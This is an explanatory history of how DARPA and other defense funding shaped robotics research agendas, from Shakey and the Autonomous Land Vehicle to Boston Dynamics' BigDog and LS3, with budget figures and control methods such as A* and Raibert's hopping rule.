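# How military research funding shaped the agendas and safety norms of robotics

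## How does the military pay for robotics research?

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act in response. In the United States, the Department of Defense (which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025) funded much of the field's development. Defense agencies paid for many of the best-known walking machines and much of the early work on self-driving vehicles. They mostly funded universities and private companies, some of which later sold robots to civilians. Researchers dispute whether the source of the money influenced what engineers tried to build and which dangers they guarded against.

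### The agencies

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the most important funder in this history. The Eisenhower administration founded it as ARPA in February 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, and charged it with preventing further technological surprises. Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* puts its staff at little more than a hundred people at any moment. It has no laboratories of its own and pays outside teams under contract. Congress gave it $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and DARPA lists a request of $5.039 billion for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

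The Navy and the Army each make grants to university scientists through their own agencies, the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office. Each agency's funding calls tend to focus on the needs of its own service. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a study of defense funding calls, cites a Navy call for artificial intelligence "for future naval applications" and an Army call for laser sensing that lists artillery targeting among the possible uses.

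The main civilian alternative is the National Science Foundation, whose $8.8 billion budget has to cover nearly every science. The administration wants to cut that budget to $4 billion in 2027, according to a University of Washington summary. At the Foundation, professors judge other professors' proposals, and the agency then largely leaves the winners alone. At DARPA, a program manager, who typically serves three to five years, designs a program, picks the teams, follows their work closely and can end their funding.

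### One program, from idea to handover

Two linked programs of the 2000s show how this works, because their creator, Larry Jackel, described the process at several stages. When Jackel came to DARPA in 2003, he knew a great deal about machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, but had no direct experience of robotics. In *Program Management at DARPA*, he recalls spending his first six months on two existing programs that were about to end, watching field tests and asking questions.

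Jackel saw vehicles getting stuck. They mapped the ground ahead with stereo cameras or laser rangefinders, then used hand-written rules to decide which parts were safe to cross. The rules failed in thickets and among fallen logs. The vehicles also drove into dead ends because their sensors measured distance only out to about 100 feet. In a 2004 talk to researchers, *Learning Navigation and Locomotion for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, Jackel showed a picture of a six-wheeled robot named Retiarius high on a mountain ridge, then admitted that he had pasted it there with Photoshop. The robot was physically capable of such a climb, but its control system was too primitive. Jackel proposed having robots learn control, as animals do.

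The funder therefore shaped the research before any professor had written a proposal, because Jackel had already decided that rough ground was the problem and that learning was the way to cross it. These ideas were not his alone, since the talk drew on a small company's experiment with a radio-controlled toy truck and a simulation by Stanford University and Lockheed Martin. In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta examine the origins of nine programs and describe a similar exchange as the archetype, in which the Defense Department identifies a need and the technical community reports what has become possible.

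An idea becomes a program when DARPA's director agrees to pay for it. Program managers prepare for their meeting with the director using a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who was director from 1975 to 1977. The questions cover cost, risk and duration, and include "Who cares?" and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be. The director approved Jackel's proposals, and DARPA started Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles, for wheeled robots, in 2004 and Learning Locomotion, for legged robots, in 2005.

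The agency then issues a solicitation, a public call that describes the research it wants and invites proposals. *ROBO-PUPPIES GO TO SCHOOL* (2005), an article on the website Military.com, excerpted the solicitation for Learning Locomotion. DARPA offered contracts of $600,000 to $800,000 and specified the method: algorithms that learn from the experience of "a legged platform confronting extreme terrain". It doubted that anyone could write adequate control rules by hand with reasonable effort. A researcher with a hand-built controller would have understood that the proposal needed to include some learning. DARPA also uses solicitations to identify needs that commercial research doesn't meet. In the call for RACER-Sim, a program on simulating off-road driving, DARPA observed that self-driving car companies were advancing fast on roads while military off-road software lagged.

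Jackel typically received five to ten times as many proposals as he could fund. He appointed and led a handful of government employees who ranked them, and the director decided how far down the list to fund. Outside professors had no vote. Reviewers in this kind of process consider military use as well as technical merit. In a later solicitation for underground robots, DARPA listed relevance to its mission as a separate criterion, alongside merit, cost and experience.

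DARPA's Learning Locomotion program funded six teams, from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford, the University of Southern California, the University of Pennsylvania and a Florida research institute. The teams did not build their own robots. DARPA paid Boston Dynamics more than $1.6 million to design, build and support identical small four-legged robots named LittleDog, and gave one to each team. LittleDog could sense very little of its surroundings. Instead, a motion-capture system around the test area tracked its position, and DARPA supplied laser scans of the artificial terrain, so the control software had almost perfect data on the ground. *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007) explains that DARPA removed perception on purpose so that the teams could concentrate on walking. This was a sensible way to divide a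 hard problem, but it also meant that DARPA decided which part of the problem the teams would work on.

DARPA also required autonomy, the robot's ability to choose and carry out actions without moment-to-moment human control. It would not commission a legged robot for teleoperation, or remote control by a person, because it believed that no single operator could manage one. Scientific American's *DARPA Pushes Machine Learning with Legged LittleDog Robot* reported that Jackel compared the task to driving a car with four steering wheels. Tom Wagner, another DARPA program manager, told the magazine that the goal was legged robots that could "accompany war fighters as they cross complex terrain".

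After three months of practice, the teams had to send in their code every month. Government staff loaded it onto an identical robot and ran it over ground the teams had not seen. To reach the next phase, a team had to meet specific targets for speed and obstacle height. These targets changed between the first announcement and the program itself.

| Learning Locomotion | Speed | Obstacle height |
|---|---|---|
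| Phase 1, as announced in 2005 | 1.5 cm/s | 6.4 cm |
| Phase 2, as announced in 2005 | 9.7 cm/s | 14.5 cm |
| Phase 1, as applied | 1.2 cm/s (0.1 leg lengths) | 4.8 cm (0.4 leg lengths) |
| Phase 2, as applied | 4.2 cm/s (0.35) | 7.8 cm (0.65) |
| Phase 3, as applied | 7.2 cm/s (0.6) | 10.8 cm (0.9) |

DARPA most likely kept the same final goal relative to leg length, even though its demands appear to have dropped. LittleDog's legs were 12 cm long, but all four of the announced figures fit a robot with 16 cm legs and the same fractions of leg length that DARPA later used for phases 1 and 3. Most likely, the robot became smaller and DARPA added a phase exactly halfway between those two.

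Teams that missed a target had to leave the program. In the early phases they did not compete for places, so any number could advance, and Jackel and colleagues say that this made the teams more willing to share methods and even code. For the third phase, DARPA planned to cut the six teams to three. The wheeled program had an easier requirement. Its teams had to beat a reference program by 10 percent on two of three final tests, and DARPA kept this margin modest so that teams could try risky ideas. All eight passed, at 1.2 to 2.2 times the reference speed.

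Frequent testing replaced the single large demonstration at the end of a program, which in the worst cases was held under conditions chosen to guarantee success. Jackel and colleagues credit their method with cutting the time needed to double off-road speed from ten years to under three. But they were evaluating their own programs, and the ten-year figure came from a report on earlier vehicles. At the end of the first phase, the slowest team was still far from doubling off-road speed.

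The last step is transition, the handover of a result to an armed service that will buy it or develop it further. Jackel planned to move the learned navigation software from small test vehicles to Spinner, a robot that a team under Carnegie Mellon had built for DARPA's Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle program. DARPA cannot count on a service wanting what it develops. The Air Force was skeptical in the 1970s even of the stealth aircraft, which became one of DARPA's most celebrated results. Heilmeier refused to go ahead without Air Force backing, and the generals gave it only on the understanding that the money would not come out of their existing programs, especially the F-16 fighter. The prototype flew in 1977, and the first operational F-117A followed in 1981. Program managers who hope for a transition therefore have good reason to consider the eventual buyer from the start.

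Not every DARPA program runs this way. Cheney and Van Atta caution that direction from the top was unusually strong from 2001 to 2008, when Tony Tether was director. Jackel's programs ran during those years. According to Fuchs, Jack Ruina, the director in the early 1960s, put scientific merit ahead of immediate military relevance. The numerical targets have lasted, however. In a recent umbrella announcement, DARPA promises that each call under it will state technical goals and metrics, and that the work will have one or two phases.

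### Basic research, applied research and dual use

The Defense Department sorts its research budget by how close the work is to use. Basic research (code 6.1) seeks knowledge "without specific applications" in mind. Applied research (6.2) has a specific use in view. Advanced technology development (6.3) turns the results into hardware or software for trials. Officials group these three codes as "science and technology". Most of the money goes to the other codes, which mainly cover prototypes, full development and upgrades to equipment already in service. In fiscal 2025, science and technology received $18.9 billion, or 13 percent of the department's main research accounts, while upgrades alone received 37 percent, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

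The codes describe the funder's purpose better than the work itself. A graduate student may see a method for choosing footholds as a question about learning, while the official who funds it sees a step toward a pack robot for soldiers. In the Mansfield Amendment of 1970, Congress barred military money for research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. The rule was short-lived, but Fuchs credits it with a lasting shift toward research that produces results sooner.

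Technology with both civilian and military applications is called dual-use, and most of what a mobile robot does fits that description. Software that chooses footholds for a military robot, for example, could also serve a rescue robot in a collapsed building. Dual use was official policy at DARPA from 1988 to about 1996, when Congress and the White House had the agency support American industries that were losing ground to foreign competitors.

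### How much money

Defense accounted for 41.2 percent of all federal spending on research and development in 2022, according to Widder and colleagues, who used Congressional Research Service figures. Less than 10 percent of that defense spending went to basic and applied research combined. Defense's share of the federal total was 50 percent in fiscal 2024, according to the Service's 2026 briefing.

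A small share of the defense budget can be a large part of a university laboratory's income. Carnegie Mellon, home to one of the leading robotics institutes, received 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department in 2023. Nationally, the department supplied 46 percent of federal money for university research in computing, 47 percent in mechanical engineering and 58 percent in electrical engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Robotics is not listed separately, but most robotics laboratories are in one of those three fields.

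The administration requested $343.7 billion for defense research, development and testing in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). But it proposed less funding for the kind of research that universities do. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) shows that basic research would fall by $207 million to $2.144 billion, and applied research by $1.072 billion to $6.087 billion. Together they would make up about 2.4 percent of the research, development and testing request. The Army's applied research funding would fall by two fifths.

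Autonomy is a spending priority for the administration. Defense One (2026) reports that in late 2025 the Defense Department folded Replicator, a 2023 initiative to field large numbers of cheap drones, into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. The request for 2027 was $54.6 billion, possibly the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable. A defense official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 figure covers all unmanned efforts, including purchases, training and upkeep, so only some of it would pay for research.

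Congress may not provide the requested money. At the Brookings Institution's July panel, *The FY 2027 Defense Budget* (2026), Michael O'Hanlon counted $102 billion for drones and other new technology within a $350 billion request for one-time funding, and the budget analyst Todd Harrison increasingly doubted that the whole defense request would pass. The bill that Senate appropriators had drafted by November 2026, which is not yet law, includes a much smaller $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomy group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

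The history of this funding includes both the abilities engineers built with it and the harms funders asked designers to prevent. Repeated requests to prevent a harm can become a safety norm, which is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about which dangers a designer must guard against and how. In Learning Locomotion, whether a team kept its funding depended on measures of speed and the height of obstacles.

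## What did defense money build in mobile robotics before 2000?

Shakey, the first mobile robot that could find its own way through a set of rooms, began as a proposal for military reconnaissance. It came from Charles Rosen's machine learning group at the Stanford Research Institute, a contract laboratory in Menlo Park, California. DARPA's *Shakey the Robot* dates the agency's support to 1966 and traces the robot's name to the way it shook as it moved. In IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*, Nils Nilsson, one of the builders, recalled a first contract of about $300,000 for 18 months. The Robot Report puts DARPA's support at $750,000.

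### Shakey

Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, a rangefinder and a bump detector, but no arm. A computer in another room controlled it, at first through a cable to the ceiling and later by radio. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes the robot's surroundings as half a dozen rooms of large geometric blocks. The team had painted the blocks so that a low-resolution camera could pick out their edges. Dark baseboards helped the robot correct its estimate of its position.

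In these rooms, Shakey could plan, find routes and rearrange simple objects (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey the Robot*). In an October 1969 test, an operator told it to push a box off a platform. Shakey could not reach the box from the floor, so it found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and pushed the box off.

The software the team finished in 1971 handled such problems with a planner called STRIPS. For each action, STRIPS stored the conditions that had to hold beforehand, the facts the action would make true and the facts it might make false. The planner then searched for a sequence of actions leading from the current facts to the goal. A second program monitored the robot's progress and made a new plan if something went wrong. The whole process was slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, a fellow researcher, thinks Shakey probably never covered one kilometer in its working life.

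The team's 1965 proposal, "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance", which the website Cybernetic Zoo reprints in *1967*, set a long-range goal of building a machine that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment" sometime between 1970 and 1980. Nilsson remembered that someone had in mind dropping the robot on a road in China to count tanks. Peter Hart, another of the builders, writes that Rosen's research motive was to combine all the branches of artificial intelligence in one machine for the first time.

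The design supports Hart, because the painted rooms did not resemble a battlefield. A visiting general asked whether the team could mount a 36-inch blade on the robot. The reconnaissance mission seems to have secured the funding but had little influence on the robot's design. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh similarly describes the founders of artificial intelligence as "brilliant boondogglers" who spent a little of the Cold War budget on their own obsessions.

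Some of the project's methods are still in use. The best known is A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest path between two points on a map. It ranks each point *n* by *f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*, where *g(n)* is the distance traveled from the start to *n* and *h(n)* is an estimate of the distance from *n* to the goal, and it always explores the point with the lowest total next. As long as the estimate is never too high, the path it returns is the shortest one. The Curiosity rover plans its routes on Mars with a descendant of A*. The project also produced an improved method for finding straight lines in images, which helps cars detect lane markings and warn drivers who drift.

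### The demand for military relevance

The Shakey project ended in 1972. Nilsson recalled DARPA's message as "no more robots", and Hart blamed the Mansfield Amendment, the short-lived rule that tied defense research to specific military functions. Congress had passed it in November 1969, during the Vietnam War, amid concern about the military's influence on university science.

Hart's explanation is too simple. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research* examined how officials had applied the rule in its first months. The armed services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. The Navy dropped a study of tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough for it to matter. DARPA interpreted the law more broadly and disqualified none of its projects. Shakey therefore survived the review, and Nilsson recalled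 that DARPA renewed the contract through 1971.

The amendment more likely hurt Shakey indirectly. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Lawrence Roberts, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1969, gave artificial intelligence its own budget line, which exposed it to more questions from the Defense Department and Congress. After the amendment, Roberts and later heads of the office had to justify the work by its immediate military use, which was hard to do for a robot that pushed painted blocks around.

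Other projects also competed for the money. Feigenbaum recalls that DARPA's interest shifted toward speech understanding and programs that stored expert knowledge. The Shakey team kept its software research going for a couple of years by having a person stand in for the robot and follow the computer's instructions, until, as Nilsson said, "DARPA saw through that".

The pressure increased after Shakey ended. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a skeptical report on artificial intelligence that was especially critical of robotics, and the Defense Department set up a panel to assess DARPA's own program. The National Research Council reports that the panel's work informed George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, and that the agency moved money from robotics into "mission-oriented direct research". The shift hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had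 committed heavily to robots.

These events can help explain why DARPA stayed away from mobile robots, but they came too late to explain why it dropped Shakey. The influence of Lighthill's report is also uncertain. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said it "didn't affect this country". The field as a whole did not shrink either. Haigh found that membership of the main professional group for artificial intelligence rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The stricter demands most affected the few laboratories that had relied on DARPA.

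### Three applications for Congress

DARPA returned to mobile robots through the Strategic Computing Initiative, a much larger program that ran from 1983 to 1993 and spent more than $1 billion on chips, faster computers and artificial intelligence. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, traces the program's political appeal to the Reagan administration's military buildup and to fear of Japan, which had announced a rival computing program in 1982.

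Two DARPA officials disagreed about how to run the Strategic Computing program. Robert Kahn, the head of the computing office, wanted to fund a broad base of technology and let applications follow. He thought it foolish to promise particular machines when nobody could predict how the research would turn out. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought politicians would not pay for a "technology base" unless they could see what it would do for a commander in the field. Congress made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones. Military applications were a possible payoff of the research in the plan of May 1983, but in the version DARPA published that October they had become the means of driving it forward.

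Clinton Kelly, an engineer who had already funded some odd machines at DARPA, including a robot that did backflips, helped define three applications: a computerized assistant for Air Force pilots, a battle-planning system for the Navy, and a self-driving scout vehicle for the Army. The Good Science Project writes in its history of the three projects that Kahn eventually relented but still felt that Cooper was imposing NASA's way of working on DARPA.

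Cooper's approach brought in money and shifted spending toward applied research. Federal funding for artificial intelligence rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. Applied research made up 69 percent of the 1988 total, or 46 percent excluding Strategic Computing. Some computer scientists protested, and a 1984 critique quoted by Salisbury attributed the plan partly to "ordinary naivete".

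The Air Force and the Navy backed their projects early. The Navy let developers set up a prototype with live data at its Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor. By 1987 the system had cut some planning jobs from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. The Army saw no pressing need for a robotic vehicle and committed no money. Kelly wanted the vehicle anyway, to force computer vision research into practical use.

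### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA wanted a vehicle that could drive itself more than 30 miles, at speeds of up to almost 40 miles per hour, to scout a battlefield and report back. Planners thought it would need a computer that could run 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when ordinary computers ran 30 or 40 million. Kelly asked experienced vision researchers for reasonable targets, found their answers too cautious and, by Kelly's account, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. Ronald Ohlander, the program manager for vision research, still considered the project "a real stretch".

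The annual budget for vision research rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the 42-month, $10.6 million contract to build the vehicle, with an option for another $6 million. The University of Maryland supplied the first vision software. In late 1984, DARPA moved the first demonstration six months earlier, to May 1985, and Martin Marietta hurried to assemble a vehicle mostly from standard parts.

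A color video camera on top of the vehicle filmed the road. The software found the road's edges in each image, calculated the center line and steered the vehicle along it. It also compared each image with earlier ones. If the new image looked unreliable, the vehicle followed a path based on the earlier images. This backup kept the vehicle moving when it drove faster than the software could process images.

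At the first demonstration, the vehicle followed a road without notable obstacles for about 1,000 meters in about 1,000 seconds, which is a slow walking pace. The vision system controlled it for about 85 percent of the way. DARPA's eventual target speed was about 18 times higher.

For the second demonstration, in November 1985, the team added a laser rangefinder and a digital map of the track. The vehicle passed on a course that included straight stretches at 10 km/h, a sharp curve and a turnaround at a junction. The backup was not allowed to take over. In 1986 the vehicle reached 20 km/h on a 10-kilometer track with some obstacles.

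The technology was less reliable than these results suggested. Changes in light, shadow or road surface made the vehicle behave differently from day to day, and the engineers began to fear that each condition would need its own vision software. They had little time to find a better approach because demonstrations, which Kelly was inviting the press to watch, could take six months to prepare. Before one demonstration, the team ran 400 tests in two months.

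For one demonstration, a contractor provided obstacle-avoidance software that worked on the demonstration road but failed in a parking lot. Anyone in a vehicle's path depends on obstacle avoidance, but the team's schedule gave it a reason to focus on making the software work in one familiar place. A test on unfamiliar ground, like those DARPA later ran with LittleDog, would probably have exposed this weakness.

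On its best run, in the summer of 1987, the vehicle used a map and its sensors to choose its own route across open country, and drove around gullies, bushes, rock outcrops and steep slopes. That November, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon called the program "too much demo-driven" and complained that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques.

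DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed, at a cost of $3–4 million a year. Few of them wanted it, and many preferred to take images from its sensors back to their own laboratories. The Army still had no requirement for such a machine, and one officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target. DARPA canceled the program in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

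Much of this evidence comes from interviews in *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), whose vehicle chapter has a section titled "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". DARPA commissioned the book and later withdrew its funding. Roland writes that a DARPA official feared a favorable history would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Kanade was not a neutral judge of Martin Marietta, because Carnegie Mellon was building its own vehicle with DARPA's money.

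### Carnegie Mellon's vehicles

Carnegie Mellon had been testing its road-following software on a robot vehicle named the Terregator, whose runs were often slow and halting. In 1985 Ohlander, who had studied at Carnegie Mellon, began to worry that Martin Marietta's deadlines would discourage the company from trying the newest vision research. He also wanted "to see what a university could do with a lot less money". In early 1986 DARPA started paying for a new vehicle, Navlab, and set aside $1.2 million for the first two. The first phase of the Autonomous Land Vehicle cost more than $13 million, though that covered much more than building vehicles. Navlab had room for computers and graduate students, who could fix a fault and try again on the spot.

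DARPA paid for both projects under the same military program, so the source of the money cannot explain why they went differently, but the terms differed. Carnegie Mellon did not have to meet a new speed target at each demonstration, so its researchers could work on accuracy first and rely on faster computers to make up the speed later. From mid-1986, Carnegie Mellon also helped install its software for map planning and obstacle detection on Martin Marietta's vehicle, so some of the credit for the 1987 run may belong to the university.

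Navlab improved gradually. Chuck Thorpe, who managed the project, joked that it was crawling at the same time as his son, who was born in 1986. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, described ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated road images. At first it performed about as well as Carnegie Mellon's hand-designed software. By 1990, Thorpe recalled, Pomerleau was ready to take it onto the Pennsylvania Turnpike.

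Pomerleau's next system, RALPH, combined parts of ALVINN with an explicit model of the road, loosely similar to the simpler methods on Martin Marietta's vehicle. In 1995 Pomerleau and another student rode from Washington to San Diego in a later Navlab that steered itself for 98 percent of the way. The other 2 percent was around 50 miles. The conditions the system could not handle included fresh, unstriped asphalt in Kansas at night.

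## Why did DARPA pay for robots with legs?

Marc Raibert, who later founded the robot company Boston Dynamics, brought his first legged robot to DARPA in a Samsonite suitcase. He was working at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California when Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics, urged him to try a project at Caltech. Raibert listed three ideas and deliberately made the first and last sound boring. Sutherland saw at once that the middle one, a robot pogo stick, was worth doing, and gave him about $3,000 to build a model.

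The model did not work, Raibert says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert*, but Sutherland, who had once worked at DARPA, took him and the suitcase to Washington. They looked into offices until they found Craig Fields, a program manager, who immediately wanted to fund the work. When Raibert moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1980, DARPA sent $250,000. Raibert does not mention a solicitation, rival proposals or targets like those Larry Jackel's teams later had to meet.

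Raibert says the idea of a practical machine "wasn't anywhere in my head". He wanted to understand how animals move and, if possible, to impress his colleagues. A few years into the work, Raibert (1986) pointed out in *Legged Robots* that wheeled and tracked vehicles could reach only about half of the earth's land, and listed military use among the applications of a machine that could reach more. Neither account gives Fields's reasons.

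DARPA did little to narrow the research. It was still paying for it when *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion* (Raibert, Brown and colleagues, 1989) described a two-legged robot that turned flips and jumped through a hoop, and a one-legged machine meant to run without gravity by bouncing between two floors. The demand for military relevance that had made Shakey so hard to defend evidently did not apply equally to every project.

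### The hopping machine

Most walking robots of the time kept at least three feet on the ground and their weight over the area between those feet, and they moved slowly enough that momentum hardly mattered. A six-legged robot that Ohio State University built in 1977 covered several yards per minute. Raibert had seen a similar machine at a conference as a graduate student and thought it was wrong, because people and animals bounce. He wanted robots to balance dynamically, staying upright by constantly moving and correcting themselves, as a runner does.

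Sutherland reached a similar view by riding his own six-legged, 1,600-pound walking machine. Insects can ignore inertia because they are small, but his machine often tipped and hit its underside on the pavement when it started or stopped. Sutherland (1983) concluded in *Walking Machine Final Report* that six was the wrong number of legs. A vehicle big enough to carry a person would have to balance, no matter how many legs it had.

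Raibert started with one leg so that he didn't have to coordinate several. His first working machine had a springy leg that pivoted at a hip, and a mechanical constraint that kept the machine from falling sideways. Its controller split hopping into three separate problems.

The first was height. The body bounced on the leg like a weight on a spring and lost some energy with each bounce. The controller estimated how high the robot had risen and adjusted the leg's next push to add more or less energy.

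The second was where to put the foot, which determined whether the robot sped up or slowed down. Engineers usually write Raibert's rule as:

*x = vT/2 + k(v − v_desired)*

Here *x* is the forward distance from the body's center to the landing point, *v* is the robot's speed, *T* is the time the foot will spend on the ground, and *k* is a constant that the engineers tune. While the foot is down, the body travels about *vT*. If the foot lands half that distance ahead, the body spends as long behind the foot, losing speed, as it then spends in front of it, gaining speed, so the two effects cancel. The second term shifts the foot away from this neutral point to correct the speed.

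Suppose the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s but should be moving at 0.8 m/s, its foot stays down for 0.2 seconds on each hop, and *k* is 0.05 seconds. The neutral point is 1.0 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.10 m ahead, and the correction is 0.05 × (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.01 m. The foot therefore lands 0.11 m ahead, slightly too far forward for a steady pace, and the robot slows down. The same rule can start a run. If the robot is hopping in place and should reach 0.8 m/s, the formula gives −0.04 m, so the foot lands 4 cm behind the center and the body tips forward.

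The third problem was keeping the body upright. The controller did this by twisting the body against the leg at the hip, but only while the foot was gripping the ground.

The controller had three parts, each of which worked independently and treated the side effects of the other two as disturbances. The team was surprised that something so simple worked. *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion* (Raibert, Brown and colleagues, 1983) reported to DARPA that the machine could run at up to 2.7 miles per hour, recover from disturbances and leap over small obstacles. Later that year, a second machine balanced on an open floor with no support.

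More legs required little new theory. A two-legged runner uses one leg at a time, so the one-legged rules apply to each leg in turn. For four legs, Raibert borrowed an idea from Sutherland's machine. If two legs push together and share the load, a controller can treat them as one "virtual leg" halfway between them. It can therefore control a trotting robot, which moves its legs in diagonal pairs, as if it were a two-legged runner.

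None of these robots could have left the building. A hydraulic pump elsewhere in the room powered the four-legged machine through hoses, and its computer needed a separate room with air conditioning. Raibert later told Scientific American, in *Robot Pack Mule to Carry Loads for G.I.s on the Move*, that the laboratory made scientific progress without worrying whether a system could work in the real world.

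### BigDog

Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 to sell simulation software. One early product was a trainer for surgeons. They enjoyed competing on it at a trade show but would not buy it. Work for Sony on a faster version of its toy robot dog brought the company back to legged robots. Boston Dynamics had no outside investors for its first 20 years or so, so a large research contract mattered more to it than to a company with venture capital.

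In 2002 DARPA requested proposals for robots inspired by biology. Raibert recalls that 42 teams applied to the program manager, Alan Rudolph, and that three won funding, including his company's BigDog and a climbing robot called RiSE. The program, Biodynotics, began paying for BigDog in 2003, and the Marine Corps and the Army later added money. This time the agency had asked for animal-like robots before Raibert proposed one, although his earlier DARPA-funded machines had helped show that such robots were possible.

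BigDog had to carry its own power and computer. Its two-stroke gasoline engine delivered about 15 horsepower and drove a pump that sent high-pressure oil to four hydraulic cylinders in each leg. Raibert told Motion System Design's *Pet projects go robotic* that his team chose an engine because useful missions would cover many miles. A battery that could run BigDog for eight hours, even at half power, would have weighed more than the robot itself, which was about 240 pounds. Fifteen horsepower is about 11 kilowatts, so eight hours at half power would take about 45 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a small electric car's battery holds.

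Heat was a problem because BigDog was so small. The team was happy when it first walked for five minutes without overheating, and Raibert said they were "practically swinging from the chandeliers" when it reached 19 minutes. It eventually walked for more than eight hours.

The hopping controller also worked outdoors. In *BigDog, the Rough-Terrain Quaduped Robot*, Raibert, Blankespoor and colleagues trace BigDog's control to the same three ingredients, with additions for slopes and uneven ground. Sensors in the joints detected when each foot touched down and how much load it carried, so BigDog could walk over rocks it had not detected in advance. When the team accidentally drove it across black ice, it scrambled and regained its balance.

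DARPA's milestone for BigDog was to walk the Guadalcanal Trail at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. The robot placed its own feet, but a skilled operator walking nearby did all the looking and steering. Raibert considers a house or an office harder than the woods, where a robot can choose any route and has almost nothing to damage. Indoors, it must not scuff the floor or bang into the walls. Walking the trail took endurance and the ability to recover from slips, so the team had little reason to work on moving carefully around people and furniture.

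### The pack mule

BigDog was an experiment in mobility, but its successor, the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), was meant to lighten the load of troops on foot. According to DARPA's *LS3*, these troops could be carrying more than 100 pounds each, and the agency wanted a robot that would carry 400 pounds of a squad's load and follow the squad through rough country.

DARPA most likely opened the program in autumn 2009 and hired Boston Dynamics the following February. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Robot Dog Projects* dates the $32 million award to February 2009, but February 2010 is much more likely. Raibert told Motion System Design that the contract began on February 1 and would last 30 months, with a first walk in 2012. A 30-month contract that began in February 2009 would have ended in summer 2011, before the robot was due to walk. The earlier year probably has some basis, though,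 because *Robot to Serve as Future Military's 'Pack Mule'* (Cronk, 2012), an article from the Defense Department's press service, puts the start of the whole five-year, $54 million program in September 2009.

The 400-pound load, about 50 pounds for each of eight people, called for strong legs and a powerful engine. Raibert had hoped to take 50 pounds off each soldier's back. The company kept hydraulic cylinders because they produce a lot of force for their weight, and Raibert wanted an engine of at least 40 horsepower, more than twice BigDog's. Raibert's own preference was another reason to use hydraulics, which he had worked with since the 1980s and says he still loves.

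DARPA also wanted the robot to travel 20 miles without refueling, on missions lasting 24 hours. These requirements favored gasoline for the same reason as before, and the legs had to carry the fuel too. The machine could weigh up to 570 kilograms when full.

To follow a squad, LS3 needed legs that could go wherever Marines went and enough autonomy that nobody had to drive it. Boston Dynamics added cameras, other sensors, and software that let it travel in three ways. It could track its leader's path as closely as possible, follow the leader but choose its own way around obstacles, or walk to a point on a map. Lt. Col. Joseph Hitt, the program manager, compared the relationship to that of "a trained animal and its handler". A squad leader would learn ten basic commands, including stop and sit.

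DARPA also wanted a quiet robot. Scientific American reported a limit of 70 decibels, well below the noise of BigDog, which its builders compared to a motorcycle. This goal conflicted with the others, because every extra pound and mile required more engine power. In September 2013 DARPA added $10 million to the contract for a quiet power supply, better reliability and protection from small arms fire, according to Washington Technology's *Boston Dynamics wins $10M contract to develop new walking robot* (2013).

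### What the Marines made of it

LS3 walked outdoors in January 2012, and field tests with Marines and soldiers began that July. Engineers operated the robot for more than a year before Marines first took over in November 2013, in the woods at Fort Devens, Massachusetts. The group included animal packers from a mountain warfare school. Raibert had said that LS3, unlike BigDog, would not need its leader to wear special clothing. But a photograph caption from the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory (2013) describes a general leading the robot while wearing a pack with thick black bands for it to track.

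The most realistic trial took place in Hawaii in July 2014, during a 22-country naval exercise. Five young Marines used an LS3, nicknamed Cujo by their company, to bring water to platoons in places that all-terrain vehicles struggled to reach. One of them, Lance Cpl. Brandon Dieckmann, said he had expected it to stumble around but found it "pretty reliable and pretty rugged" (Dietz, 2014, *Meeting LS3*). He estimated that it could handle 70 to 80 percent of the ground the Marines crossed. It had trouble walking across the side of a hill and sometimes fell, but it could usually get up by itself, and one person could roll it over if it couldn't.

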